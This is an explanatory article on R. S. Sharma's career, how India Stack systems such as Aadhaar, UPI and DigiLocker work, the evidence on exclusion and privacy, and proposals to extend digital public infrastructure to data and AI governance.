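# R. S. Sharma, India Stack and digital public infrastructure as a model for AI governance

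## R. S. Sharma's career and how India Stack works

India Stack is a set of digital systems that India built for identity, payments and data sharing. It includes Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. It also includes DigiLocker, a government service for fetching and sharing official documents, and the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a design for sharing personal data with the person's recorded consent. Public bodies and private firms build their own services on these shared systems, using common technical rules. Some people want to reuse this pattern for AI governance, which means the laws, standards, institutions and technical controls that shape how people build and use AI.

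R. S. (Ram Sewak) Sharma, a retired Indian civil servant, ran the agency that built Aadhaar and later held senior posts in telecoms, health and digital commerce. Sharma has written in favour of shared public systems of this kind. Most of the argument for extending this approach to AI comes from other people, and Sharma has little on record about it. But Sharma has long experience of building and regulating the systems that the argument relies on.

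### Sharma's posts

Sharma joined the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, in 1978, and has degrees in mathematics and computer science. From 2009 to 2013 Sharma was the first director general of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which issues Aadhaar numbers. IIT Kanpur's *Short CV of Dr. RS Sharma* credits Sharma with the overall design and implementation of Aadhaar, in close collaboration with the authority's first chairman, Nandan Nilekani. The government created UIDAI in January 2009 as an office attached to the Planning Commission, and it had no statute of its own until the Aadhaar Act of 2016, according to the state auditor's report, CAG's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021). That delay complicates the claim that India Stack's law and technology were designed together.

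After a period as secretary of the electronics department, Sharma chaired the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) from 2015 to 2020. This job was different because a telecom regulator sets the terms on which private companies compete but runs no network itself. Under Sharma, TRAI backed net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic alike. Sharma also pushed for television set-top boxes that would work with any provider, a small example of interoperability, which means that systems run by different organisations can work together through common technical standards.

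In early 2021 the government brought Sharma out of retirement to lead CoWIN, the online platform for Covid-19 vaccination, and to head the National Health Authority, a post Sharma held until January 2023. CoWIN took bookings, verified identities, recorded doses and issued certificates. It managed more than 2.2 billion doses, according to *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau.

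Sharma served as non-executive chair of the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) in 2024. Inc42's *R S Sharma Steps Down As Non-Executive Chairperson Of ONDC* reported that Sharma left after three months for personal reasons but kept a seat on the advisory council. ONDC is a government-backed network that uses a common protocol to connect buyers and sellers across different shopping apps, so a shop can reach a company's customers without joining its marketplace. It had about 116,000 retail sellers in December 2025, according to PIB. Subsidies have helped the protocol attract sellers. Inc42 also described cash incentives that ONDC pays to participating companies, which spend them on customer discounts. Sharma now teaches technology and policy at IIT Kanpur.

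### What counts as digital public infrastructure

Systems like these are generally called digital public infrastructure (DPI). Ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed on a description of DPI in Bengaluru in August 2023. Their *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) describes it as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable". Under this description, the systems can use open standards. They give equitable access to public or private services across a whole society, and they operate under laws and "enabling rules" that promote development, inclusion, innovation, trust and competition while respecting human rights.

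This description is permissive. DPI "can" use open standards, and the ministers supported open-source software without requiring it. In the framework annexed to the document, "public" can refer to public benefit and access rather than state ownership, subject to oversight by public authorities. The ministers also called DPI an evolving concept that countries may adapt and rename.

Open-source software is therefore a separate thing. It is code that anyone may read, copy and change, and a country can run DPI on closed code. Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma (2025), in *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*, put open-source software in the category of "digital public goods", along with open data and open AI models. Such goods can serve as components of DPI without being DPI themselves. (The Sharma among these editors is Pranjal Sharma, an economic analyst.)

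DPI also differs from an ordinary government website. A city's page for paying property tax is a finished service that one department builds and runs. DPI supplies a part, such as an identity check, that a bank, a phone company or another department can build into its own service. They usually connect to it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program requests something from another. Srinivasan and colleagues place India midway between countries where private platforms own the whole system and countries where the state builds everything.

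Indian officials use the label "DPI" loosely. PIB applies it to CoWIN, the computerisation of the courts and the government's procurement marketplace, while Srinivasan and colleagues call CoWIN a digital public good. CoWIN seems closer to a finished government service than a shared component. A label this broad includes successes that owe little to the design, which matters when someone cites the record of "India's DPI" as evidence.

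The term "India Stack" has drifted in the same way. Parsheera's *Stack is the New Black?* recounts that the industry think tank iSPIRT came up with the idea of a set of technologies that would let people transact remotely, without paper or cash, and with their consent. iSPIRT described four layers. The government has since claimed the brand and extended it to one sector after another.

### Aadhaar: enrolment and authentication

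A person enrols at a centre where an operator types in their name, address, date of birth and gender, scans supporting documents, and captures ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph. The software encrypts all of this as a single packet and uploads it to the Central Identities Data Repository, the database that holds every Aadhaar number with its holder's details.

UIDAI's *Aadhaar generation & issue* describes the checks that follow. Automated tests confirm that the packet is intact and that the address, postcode and operator are valid. A comparison of names and other personal details then catches innocent duplicates, such as a second enrolment by someone who heard nothing for a few days. Staff look for gross errors, such as a photograph that does not fit the stated age or gender. Matching systems from three vendors then compare the applicant's biometrics with every set already on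 file. The vendors receive a reference number instead of the person's identity, and UIDAI ties incentives to their accuracy. Human reviewers examine each apparent match so that a machine's mistake does not stop a real person from enrolling. UIDAI allots a number only after these checks, then passes the data to its authentication system and posts a letter.

Aadhaar checks each newcomer against everyone already enrolled, so a database of n people requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons in all. PIB puts the Aadhaar numbers generated by March 2026 at more than 1.44 billion, which gives roughly 10¹⁸ pairs. Even a matcher that wrongly paired two strangers only once in a trillion comparisons would produce about a million false matches. No single fingerprint reader is that accurate, so Aadhaar combines fingerprints with iris scans and uses human reviewers.

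Duplicates still get through. UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019, and CAG found different residents holding numbers with the same biometric data. The cancelled numbers are under 0.04 per cent of the 1.29 billion generated by March 2021, but they include only the duplicates that UIDAI found. Young children are a known weak point because UIDAI does not capture biometrics below the age of five and can tell these children apart only by their personal details and link to a parent.

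Authentication is a check that a person is who they claim to be, and it is a far lighter task, because the system compares one person with one record. Take a customer at a bank counter:

1. The customer gives an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. An iris scan, a face scan or a one-time code sent to the customer's phone can serve instead.
2. The bank's software encrypts these and sends them to UIDAI through an authentication service agency, a go-between with a secure connection to the repository.
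3. UIDAI's system retrieves the record for that number, compares the two, and returns a digitally signed "yes" or "no".

In this basic form the bank learns nothing else. With e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), the customer also consents to UIDAI sending the bank their name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph. The bank can then open an account without paper. The fingerprints and iris scans on file stay with UIDAI.

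Aadhaar verification also works offline. A hotel can check in a guest with a QR code and the Aadhaar app, without photocopying the card, according to The Pioneer's *Aadhaar App crosses 3.1 crore downloads in 5 months of launch* (2026).

UIDAI handled about 27 billion authentications in the financial year 2024–25, or about 74 million a day. By September 2026 the daily figure was around 100 million, and more than 600 organisations were using the service, according to UIDAI's chairman, Neelkantha Mishra, in Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026). These are counts of requests, so one person may account for several in a day, and a retry after a failed attempt can add to the total.

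### UPI: how 100 rupees changes hands

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates UPI. Its central computer system, the switch, passes messages between banks. Suppose a customer who uses the PhonePe app and banks with State Bank of India owes 100 rupees to a shopkeeper who uses Google Pay and banks with HDFC Bank.

1. The customer scans the shop's QR code, which contains the shopkeeper's UPI address. PhonePe sends the address to NPCI through a partner bank, and NPCI obtains the shopkeeper's registered name from the bank behind the Google Pay address.
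2. The customer checks the name, enters 100 rupees and types a secret PIN. NPCI's own software inside the app encrypts the PIN, so PhonePe cannot read it.
3. NPCI sends a debit request to State Bank of India. The bank checks the PIN and the balance, takes 100 rupees from the account and confirms.
4. NPCI sends a credit request to HDFC Bank, which adds 100 rupees to the shopkeeper's account and confirms. If this step fails, the customer's bank returns the money.
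5. NPCI notifies both apps, normally within seconds of the first scan.

At this point no money has moved between the two banks. NPCI adds up what each bank owes the others and settles the differences several times a day through the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. If State Bank customers have paid HDFC customers 50 million rupees since the last settlement, and 42 million has gone the other way, State Bank owes HDFC 8 million.

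Neither app holds the money at any stage, so the customer can switch from PhonePe to a rival without changing banks, and the shopkeeper doesn't need to care which app the customer prefers.

UPI carried 24.72 billion transactions worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). That is 824 million a day, averaging about 1,260 rupees each. In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of India's payment transactions by number but only 9.6 per cent by value, according to central bank figures in Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). UPI's success is in small everyday payments, while large transfers go through a separate system that the Reserve Bank runs.

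### DigiLocker: fetching a signed document

A DigiLocker user who wants a driving licence on their phone selects the transport authority, enters the licence number and gives consent. DigiLocker sends a request to the authority's server, which finds the record, checks that it belongs to the account holder, and returns a digitally signed licence. The account stores a link to the authority's record, so the authority remains the source of the document.

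To make the signature, the authority's software computes a short code from the file's contents and locks it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm where the file came from, and changing a single letter makes the check fail. When a bank later wants to see the licence, the user approves the request and the bank receives the signed version, which it can verify this way, unlike a photograph of a plastic card.

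The electronics minister told Parliament that DigiLocker had 724 million registered users by August 2026 and offered 5,437 types of document or service at the end of July, according to IANS's *DigiLocker reaches more than 72.43 crore registered users* (2026). The minister also reported about 729 million document access transactions over three years, or roughly one per registered user, so registration is a poor guide to use. Announcements of new documents don't show use either. Four states added their family identity records in June 2026, and the 370 million people in the headline of IANS's *DigiLocker Adds Family IDs for 37 Crore Citizens* (2026) could then fetch their records, but each still had to choose to do so.

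### Who owns the systems, and how open they are

| System | Owner | Who may build on it | Open parts | Closed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar and e-KYC | UIDAI, a statutory authority under the electronics ministry | Organisations that UIDAI approves | Published API specifications | Central database, matching software, source code |
| UPI | NPCI, a not-for-profit company whose shareholders are mainly banks | Member banks; app companies with NPCI's approval and a partner bank | Message standards common to all participants | The switch and its source code |
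| DigiLocker | The electronics ministry | Organisations that register to issue or request documents | Published API specifications | The live service and its user accounts |

"Open" mostly means that an outside developer can learn how to connect and, once approved, connect on the same technical terms as everyone else. It does not mean being able to inspect the code or run a rival copy. ONDC goes further because its underlying protocol is public. In 2021 the government also promised to make CoWIN's code open-source.

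UIDAI charged banks and mobile operators nothing for authentication until March 2019, which CAG criticised as contrary to UIDAI's own regulations. Some of the early take-up that admirers attribute to good interfaces probably happened because the service was free.

Private companies do much of the work even in systems the state owns. UIDAI had only 349 staff at the end of March 2021, many of them on loan from other departments or supplied by contractors, and it depends on outside firms for enrolment, matching and authentication links. It also keeps expanding what partners can do, and a software kit released in September 2026 lets banks and businesses run face authentication locally, according to Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026).

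The operators can enforce their technical rules automatically, which few regulators can do. Every UPI payment passes through NPCI's switch and every online Aadhaar check through UIDAI's repository, so a request that breaks the rules fails immediately, without an inspector or court. UIDAI's software could reject a badly formed request from a bank, but UIDAI still had to send an auditor to find out what the bank did with a customer's data afterwards. CAG found that UIDAI had admitted organisations to the authentication system without first verifying their infrastructure, and that it had not ensured audits of the client systems that might be storing biometric data.

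## Sharma's case for shared public systems, and Aadhaar's record

Sharma makes the case for shared public systems in newspaper columns, interviews and a memoir, *The Making of Aadhaar* (2020). His argument has four premises: the state should build general-purpose components, other organisations should be able to connect to these and build their own services, the components should collect very little personal data, and slow adoption harms the public. Anyone who wants to copy India Stack in AI governance relies on the same premises, which have been tested longest in Aadhaar.

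### One identity system, many uses

Sharma's case starts with people who have no identity documents. In *The UID pioneer thinks Aadhaar controversies miss the point* (2017), Sharma tells of a widow in Hamirpur village who could not cash a government cheque for 25,000 rupees because she had no bank account and could not open one without an identity document. The village head eventually got her a card under the rural jobs scheme, which a bank accepted. Sharma says a person with two documents can easily get a third, but a person with none is stuck. Aadhaar's other aim was to stop welfare money from going to people who did not exist or who claimed twice.

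Sharma favoured a component that many schemes could share over another card for another scheme. At a panel in January 2019, reported by Founding Fuel, he said that Aadhaar did only two things: it gave each person a unique identity and authenticated them online. A driving licence needs that identity plus proof that the holder can drive, which the transport authority can supply. *Why Delaying Tech Reforms Hurts Everyone* (Sharma, 2025) calls such systems "horizontal" because each supports many applications, and cites e-KYC, electronic signatures and DigiLocker as services built on Aadhaar. Building on a finished component can be very quick. Srinivas, a fellow civil servant whose *BOOK REVIEW* of the memoir is friendly, reports that officials took one week to go from the idea to the launch of a service that lets pensioners prove with a fingerprint that they are still alive.

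The economist Reetika Khera, who edited the collection *Dissent on Aadhaar*, disputes the claim that many Indians lacked legal identity, sometimes using the government's own data, as Firstpost noted. UIDAI's reply to a right-to-information request in 2015 showed that about 99.97 per cent of Aadhaar holders had enrolled with documents they already owned. This undermines the story of the widow as a picture of the typical enrollee, but it does less to weaken the case for a common component, since a person can own a ration card that no bank will accept.

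Compulsion is the more serious objection. If enough services ask for the same number, nobody can decline to have one. Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar*, describes the number as "de facto compulsory" for welfare, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) described banks and phone companies pressing customers daily to link their accounts while a constitutional challenge was still pending. Sharma replies that the designers conceived Aadhaar as voluntary, but that an agency does nothing wrong by making sure a beneficiary is genuine. By calling mandatory use "a public policy question" at the 2019 panel, he conceded that compulsion happened and assigned the decision to someone else.

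Open interfaces also do not guarantee that anyone will use them, or use them well. India launched a digital health records system in September 2021, when Sharma ran the National Health Authority. Vision IAS's *From airports to banking, why delaying tech reforms hurts everyone* (2025), a summary of Sharma's article, describes the system as still underused, partly because private healthcare providers resist it. Aadhaar can remove invented claimants from a list, but fraud can still be committed in the names of real people. Ramanathan, in *The future of technology*, recounts a 2020 newspaper investigation into scholarships in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Middlemen had collected people's Aadhaar details and fingerprints and claimed scholarships in their names. One man said that he and his wife received 10,700 rupees each and handed over half.

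The savings figures also call for caution. In 2017 Sharma credited Aadhaar with saving more than 200 billion rupees in cooking-gas subsidies alone, against a total project cost of under 100 billion. But world oil prices had fallen steeply in the preceding years, and lower prices reduce a fuel subsidy regardless of who receives it.

### Little data, linked one way

Nilekani wrote to the prime minister in May 2010 that India needed a privacy law. None came, so the designers tried to build privacy protection into the system. UIDAI limited the typed details to four and rejected a strong suggestion to add place of birth. The Aadhaar number is random, so it reveals nothing about the holder's home or family. Links to other services run only one way. For example, a bank knows its customer's Aadhaar number, but UIDAI does not know the customer's bank account. Sharma told the 2019 panel that the designers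 chose this arrangement to prevent profiling.

"Minimal" fairly describes the typed details but is less apt for the biometrics. A contributor from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, raised concerns about the biometrics in *Aadhaar is very poorly designed*, a newspaper debate in which Sharma also took part. A fingerprint can identify someone who is unconscious or unwilling, while a smart card with a PIN works only if its owner cooperates. The contributor wanted UIDAI to switch to such cards and destroy the central biometric database. UIDAI also kept authentication logs for five years. It did not record the purpose of each check, but the time and the identity of the device often make the purpose easy to guess.

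Sharma replied in the same debate that only biometrics could ensure one number per person, that the holder must physically take part in each biometric check, and that anyone can lock their number against use. The first point is a strong argument for using biometrics at enrolment, because officials cannot tell from a smart card that its owner has enrolled twice. But it does not explain why a person buying rice must give a fingerprint every month. India could have used biometrics to remove duplicates and cards for everything afterwards.

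The number itself is a further problem because, as FactorDaily's *Dear Mr R S Sharma* pointed out, it is random only until UIDAI assigns it. After that, anyone can use it to match records about the same person. The Wire reported that around 210 websites had published personal information linked to Aadhaar, and researchers estimated that four of them alone exposed 130 million people. Sharma denied that this was a leak, arguing that the number is not private and that India's transparency law requires the government to publish lists of beneficiaries. One-way linking stops UIDAI from assembling a profile, but it doesn't stop an outsider who holds two databases that both contain the number. The contributor from the Centre for Internet and Society had proposed giving each organisation a substitute token instead, and UIDAI introduced a version of this in 2018, after it had issued more than a billion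 numbers.

### The cost of delay

Sharma's 2025 article is mostly a list of reforms that came late. Talks with the finance ministry and the Reserve Bank about accepting Aadhaar as proof of identity for bank accounts began in 2010–11, but the Reserve Bank didn't give permission until August 2013. Efforts to have the telecoms department accept Aadhaar for SIM cards began in 2011–12 and succeeded in 2016, after what Sharma calls vague "security concerns". Vision IAS's summary also lists a public Wi-Fi scheme that stalled for three years and a proposal for express lanes at airports, which officials rejected in 2014–15 and which had no equivalent until 2022.

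The mechanism is plausible. A bank that can check identity electronically spends less on each new customer, so it can afford to serve poorer ones, and each year that banks lack permission to do these checks leaves some of those people without accounts. Sharma notes that 82 per cent of Indian adults now hold bank accounts and says that millions could have had them sooner. But the government began a mass campaign to open basic accounts in 2014, and Sharma's figure does not separate the effect of cheaper identity checks from that of the campaign.

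Officials who hesitated also had better reasons than Sharma acknowledges in his article. Ramanathan quotes a 2016 blog post in which Sharma conceded that UIDAI started with no data showing that biometrics would be accurate enough, and compared the project to a "Moon shot". UIDAI published its first study of iris authentication in September 2012, and little more than three months later the authorities began requiring Aadhaar for rations, cooking gas and, in Delhi, marriage registration.

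Sharma's examples and the critics' examples concern different decisions. Allowing people to open a bank account with Aadhaar gives them another option, so delay harms those who would have used it. Requiring a fingerprint match for subsidised grain takes an option away, and the harm comes from acting too quickly. An argument for speed in the first case therefore does not apply to the second.

### Exclusion at the ration shop

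Founding Fuel paraphrases Sharma as saying that exclusion comes from the uses of Aadhaar, not from Aadhaar itself. UIDAI anticipated the problem but relied on the organisations delivering services to prevent it. Sharma recalled in 2017 that when activists asked what would happen if a fingerprint failed, "we promised that the service delivery organisation will have to ensure" that nobody lost out.

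The best test comes from Jharkhand, where the government planned to put fingerprint readers in the shops that sell subsidised grain. The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar arranged for it to install them in random order, and report the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025). The experiment covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Of these sub-districts, 87 chosen at random got the readers early, and the other 45 served as a comparison. In the shops with readers, a household could collect its grain only if a member with an Aadhaar number linked to the ration card passed the check.

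On its own, the fingerprint requirement did not reduce theft, because shopkeepers could still give households less than their due after a successful match. The average household received about as much grain as before and spent slightly more time and money collecting it. But this average obscures a larger loss among the nearly one quarter of households that had no linked number at the start. The value of what they received fell by about 10 per cent, which is little more than 2 per cent when spread over all households.

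In mid-2017 the state began using the readers' records to set grain deliveries, deducting any grain the records showed a shop had left over. Theft fell substantially, but many shopkeepers had already sold the grain that was supposed to be in stock, and they passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. Across the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The evidence for the second stage is weaker than for the first because the state changed the rule everywhere at once, so the economists had to compare results before and after.

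Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how officials managed the transition, which supports Sharma's case. Using the same readers, the state would have done much less harm if it had linked every household's number before making the check compulsory, or had written off the missing grain and started afresh.

Other evidence suggests that some failures come from the component itself. According to Ramanathan, Sharma told an interviewer in 2011 that hard manual work wears down fingerprints and that this would be a problem for authentication. UIDAI's pilot had nonetheless left out very remote areas with specialised workers such as tea pickers, to avoid over-representing their poor prints. When fingerprints later failed in ration shops, UIDAI issued guidance telling agencies to try other fingers, the iris, another family member or a code sent by phone, and after that a card or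 PIN. Worn fingerprints limit the technology in any programme that relies on fingerprints. Khera adds that some people are shut out at enrolment, before any agency has made a rule about use.

The national figures conflict. The India Forum (2026) reports that in a 2019 election survey, 28 per cent of households with ration cards said they had been denied grain because of a missing Aadhaar number, a failed match or a technical fault. It also cites more than a hundred starvation deaths that the Right to Food campaign documented between 2015 and 2019, and links many of them to Aadhaar, though Aadhaar's role in any single death is hard to establish. Global Voices' *#MarginalizedAadhaar* (2020) reports a survey of 167,000 people in which 92 per cent were satisfied with Aadhaar, but disputes the survey's conclusions. Both surveys could be right, because a household turned away once in several years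 may still be satisfied overall, and 8 per cent of India's adults is a very large number of people.

### The Twitter challenge and the farm payment

On 28 July 2018 Sharma, then chairman of TRAI, published his Aadhaar number on Twitter with a challenge: "Show me one concrete example where you can do any harm to me!" He wanted to prove that "Aadhaar number disclosure cannot cause any harm", as a column quoted in The Quint's *Have Not Lost the Challenge Yet* put it.

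Within a day, a French security researcher had posted Sharma's address, date of birth and alternative phone number, according to The Indian Express' *Digital Native* (2018). Business Today's *TRAI chief RS Sharma says did not lose Aadhaar challenge* (2018) reported that others found a tax number, a voter ID and a frequent-flyer number. Someone sent one rupee to his bank account through UPI.

In *Truth fears no trolls* (2018), Sharma went through these one by one. The phone number came from an internet search. An impostor had talked the airline into revealing the frequent-flyer number, but failed to book a first-class ticket to New York. Requests to take money out of the account needed Sharma's approval, which Sharma did not give. More than 500 attempts to authenticate as Sharma failed, because each needed a six-digit code sent to Sharma's phone. (Even if all 500 had been guesses at a fresh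 code, the chance that any would succeed was about one in 2,000.) Sharma concluded that "nothing was hacked".

That is right about the central database, and The Wire, a critical outlet, agreed that none of the details came from it. But the critics had mostly been making a different claim. The Quint's *Dear Mr Sharma, the Aadhaar Harm is Real, Time to Recognise It* argued that the number could be used to exploit weaknesses in other government apps and websites. Sharma was also unusually well protected. He had a regulator's standing and an expert's knowledge of the system, and according to The Week's *Selling the dream* (2020), he changed the passwords on his bank, email and social media accounts when the attacks began. A labourer whose benefits depend on a borrowed phone is in a weaker position. The lawyer Arvind Datar thought the whole exercise was beside the point because, as he wrote in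 *A defence without aadhaar* (2018), critics wanted only the freedom not to have the number.

The official advice was confused as well. As The Quint pointed out, UIDAI had said in March 2018 that nobody could harm a person simply by knowing their number, but on 31 July, three days after the tweet, it told people to avoid publishing it. Scroll.in's *I'm not saying anyone should share their Aadhaar number publicly* reports that Sharma also said others should not follow his example. Nine days later, he wrote that people should not be afraid to share the number "whenever and wherever needed". His two statements are compatible if sharing means giving the number to a bank rather than posting it online, but that is a narrower claim than the one the challenge was supposed to prove.

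PM-KISAN, a central government scheme, pays small farmers 6,000 rupees a year in three instalments. The Quint's *Ex-TRAI & UIDAI Chief RS Sharma Finds PM KISAN Cash* reports that someone registered Sharma for it on 8 January 2020 and that the government's payment system accepted the entry six days later. Three payments of 2,000 rupees arrived between March and August. Sharma owns farmland but did not qualify because he pays income tax. He had not applied, and in September he wrote to the bank to ask where the money came from. He blamed the state government for failing to check eligibility.

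This may not be the harm that Sharma had dared people to cause. Nobody has shown who made the registration or that they took the number from the tweet. The money went to Sharma's own account, so it is hard to see what a fraudster would have gained. An official working from land records could have made the entry by mistake.

The episode is better evidence about welfare databases. Sharma had argued in the newspaper debate that a biometric check requires the individual to take part, but here a scheme accepted a valid Aadhaar number and paid out without Sharma taking part. The payment went to the right person, but Sharma was not eligible for it, and Aadhaar verifies only identity. Sharma's case was one of many. Nayak (2021), in *RTI reveals*, used official disclosures to put the scheme's payments to ineligible people at more than 13.6 billion rupees.

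### What the Supreme Court decided

India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one on 26 September 2018, two months after the tweet. The government could go on requiring the number for income tax and for subsidies and benefits paid from central funds. The majority accepted that Aadhaar collected little data and helped poor people claim what they were due. On exclusion, it relied on the government's assurance that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because an identity check had failed.

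The Court ended the compulsory linking of Aadhaar to bank accounts and SIM cards, and struck down the provision that let private companies demand authentication under a contract. It barred schools from requiring the number for admission, and cut the time UIDAI could keep authentication logs from five years to six months. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act because the government had passed it as a money bill, a type of bill on taxing and spending that the upper house of Parliament cannot block.

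The government restored private companies' access to Aadhaar in 2019, first by ordinance, which Ramanathan calls "a use of extraordinary executive power". Banks and phone companies could again use Aadhaar to identify customers who agreed.

### Design and the rules for its use

These reversals partly support Sharma's distinction. Between 2017 and 2019 the rules on who could demand an Aadhaar number changed twice, while the repository, the readers and the signed "yes" or "no" stayed much the same. Such components can operate under permissive or coercive rules, so it makes sense to hold ministers and agencies responsible for the choice. According to The Week, Sharma has also admitted that the lack of a law behind UIDAI in its early years hurt the project.

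But the same flexibility means that good design protects people less than Sharma suggests. A system that asks for only four personal details can later become a requirement for getting food rations, without any change to its code. Its designers also influence which rules are easy to apply. Once everyone has a single ID number that is cheap to check, a ministry can make the check compulsory with one notification.

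The ration shops show how unevenly this works. UIDAI and the scheme's administrators required households to pass an Aadhaar check to collect their grain, and required that households unable to pass get it some other way. They built the first rule into the machine, which applied it every time, but only instructed shopkeepers to follow the second.

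## Whether the India Stack model can govern data and AI

Supporters of techno-legal regulation want to design technical systems that partly enforce legal duties, including protective duties like those the ration-shop software left to shopkeepers. India's plans for AI rely on this approach. Sharma has a record on applying it to personal data but has said very little about AI.

### Sharma on data, and on AI

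Under Sharma, TRAI issued *Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data in the Telecom Sector* on 16 July 2018, twelve days before the Twitter challenge. TRAI declared that each user owns their personal data and that the companies holding it are "mere custodians". It recommended separate consent for each purpose, a right to withdraw that consent, and a ban on pre-ticked boxes. It also said companies should collect only the data a service needs. Its example was a torch app, which has to switch on the phone's light but often asks for access to the contact list and microphone too.

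TRAI was cautious about how much consent and software could achieve. It held that a company stays accountable for unintended harm even when the user has agreed to share the data. It also considered an automated system for auditing how companies use personal data, but recommended nothing for the time being. Such a system would have to inspect every packet of internet traffic, which could itself invade privacy. Software would also struggle to judge whether a privacy notice was adequate, because companies word them in so many ways. TRAI thought a mixture of software and human auditors might suit India better.

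The telecoms department did not take up the recommendations but passed them to the committee then working on a general data protection law, according to SFLC.in's *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector*.

These were TRAI's collective views. Sharma wrote under his own name in *Health ID*, his reply as head of the National Health Authority to an October 2021 newspaper editorial about digital health IDs. He argued that people gave explicit consent at the vaccination site, could opt out later, and had to approve any sharing of their records. Hospitals and clinics would keep the records themselves, so a thief who broke into one server could not take everything. He also argued that existing law and a health data policy were enough to proceed without a dedicated data protection act.

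In 2018 TRAI had called the existing protection for telecom customers insufficient, and Parliament had passed no general data protection law since. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the health system had its own policy. But Sharma was more willing to rely on existing law when he was building a system than TRAI had been when it was regulating systems run by others.

The article does not mention AI, and Sharma has since proposed extending DPI to the power sector. *Digital Public Infrastructure model can transform power sector* (The Tribune, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he called for open standards so that utilities could share data. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, where Sharma is a senior adviser, lists digital identity, cybersecurity and telecoms among his subjects but not AI. It also says he leads the technology committee of SEBI, India's securities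 regulator. A SEBI working group presented its report on AI guidelines to that committee before a 2025 consultation, according to FinTech BizNews' *Guidelines For Responsible Usage Of AI/Ml In Indian Securities Markets*. It is unclear whether Sharma led the committee then, and the guidelines are not evidence of his own opinions.

### What others propose for AI

Amitabh Kant makes the wider claim most directly. Kant used to run NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and was India's negotiator during its G20 presidency. According to Deccan Herald, he said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that AI development should be open-source and follow the blueprint of DPI, especially UPI. He wanted a public layer on which private companies would compete, and warned that AI could otherwise produce a deeply unequal society.

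Kant's claim that India's digital ecosystem worked "because our models were open-sourced" is questionable, since the code of UPI's switch and Aadhaar's matching software is closed. In *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India*, Trikanad, Katira and colleagues (2026) examined six Indian systems and found only sparse open-source code around a core that outsiders cannot inspect. UPI's success is better evidence for common technical standards than for open code.

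Prime Minister Narendra Modi's version is looser. Srinivasan and colleagues recount that Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that India had built DPI for more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost, on an open network with regulations. He was describing an achievement rather than a mechanism for controlling AI.

People in this debate mix together three proposals. One is to use AI inside public systems, which Gateway House's *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026) calls "AI for DPI". For example, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'* that UIDAI is preparing for people to let AI agents authenticate on their behalf.

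"DPI for AI" means supplying the inputs to AI as shared infrastructure. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies can use more than 38,000 of its graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. ICTworks puts the price of using them at under 100 rupees an hour, and counts 5,722 datasets and 251 models on the mission's sharing platform.

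Using infrastructure to govern AI goes further than using it to widen access. Cheap processors help a start-up build a medical chatbot, but they don't stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice. Kant's speech was mostly about access and competition, as is much of NITI Aayog's *DPI@2047 for Viksit Bharat* (2026), a roadmap whose expert council includes Nilekani. It recommends open training data, affordable computing and models that understand Indian languages, so that a farmer can ask aloud about a pest and get a useful answer. The roadmap also lists safety frameworks as a need and proposes clear terms of use for shared data, which existing or new regulators would oversee.

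The electronics ministry's India AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, come closer to governance. They set out seven principles, including fairness and accountability, and recommend integrating AI with DPI. According to Gateway House, they also suggest algorithmic audits and privacy-enhancing technology, but do not specify how limits on the purpose of data collection apply to AI training. India has no comprehensive AI law. Avasarala and Kunhambu (2025), in *SEBI's Consultation Paper and the winds of AI Governance*, point out that light-touch policy has therefore left much of the work of governing AI to sector regulators.

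What infrastructure can enforce depends on the case. The four below begin with the one that suits India Stack best.

### A loan applicant's bank records

DEPA is already used in finance. Suppose a tailor who wants to borrow 200,000 rupees for new sewing machines has no property to pledge, but has a bank account that shows steady income. A consent manager, an intermediary that records a person's consent and passes data between institutions, can send the account history to the lender. In finance, consent managers are called Account Aggregators, and the Reserve Bank has licensed them under rules it issued in 2016.

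1. The lender asks the aggregator for twelve months of statements, giving its purpose and how long it will keep them.
2. The aggregator shows this request to the tailor, who chooses which accounts to share and approves or refuses.
3. If the tailor approves, the aggregator creates a digitally signed consent record. It states who may receive which data, for what purpose and until when.
4. The tailor's bank checks the signature and the terms, then encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them.
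5. The aggregator passes on the encrypted package, which it cannot read. The lender opens it and assesses the loan.

The software lets the bank automatically refuse a request that has expired or that asks for more than the tailor approved, and it logs who asked for what. The tailor also doesn't have to hand over a bank password or a folder of photocopies. In 2018 TRAI wanted a similar framework for telecom data.

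But the controls are much weaker once the lender has opened the statements. It could keep a copy past the agreed date, or use its credit model to infer from pharmacy payments that the tailor is ill. Withdrawing consent stops further transfers but doesn't recover the data already sent. A lender that turns away everyone who declines to share also makes consent nearly compulsory.

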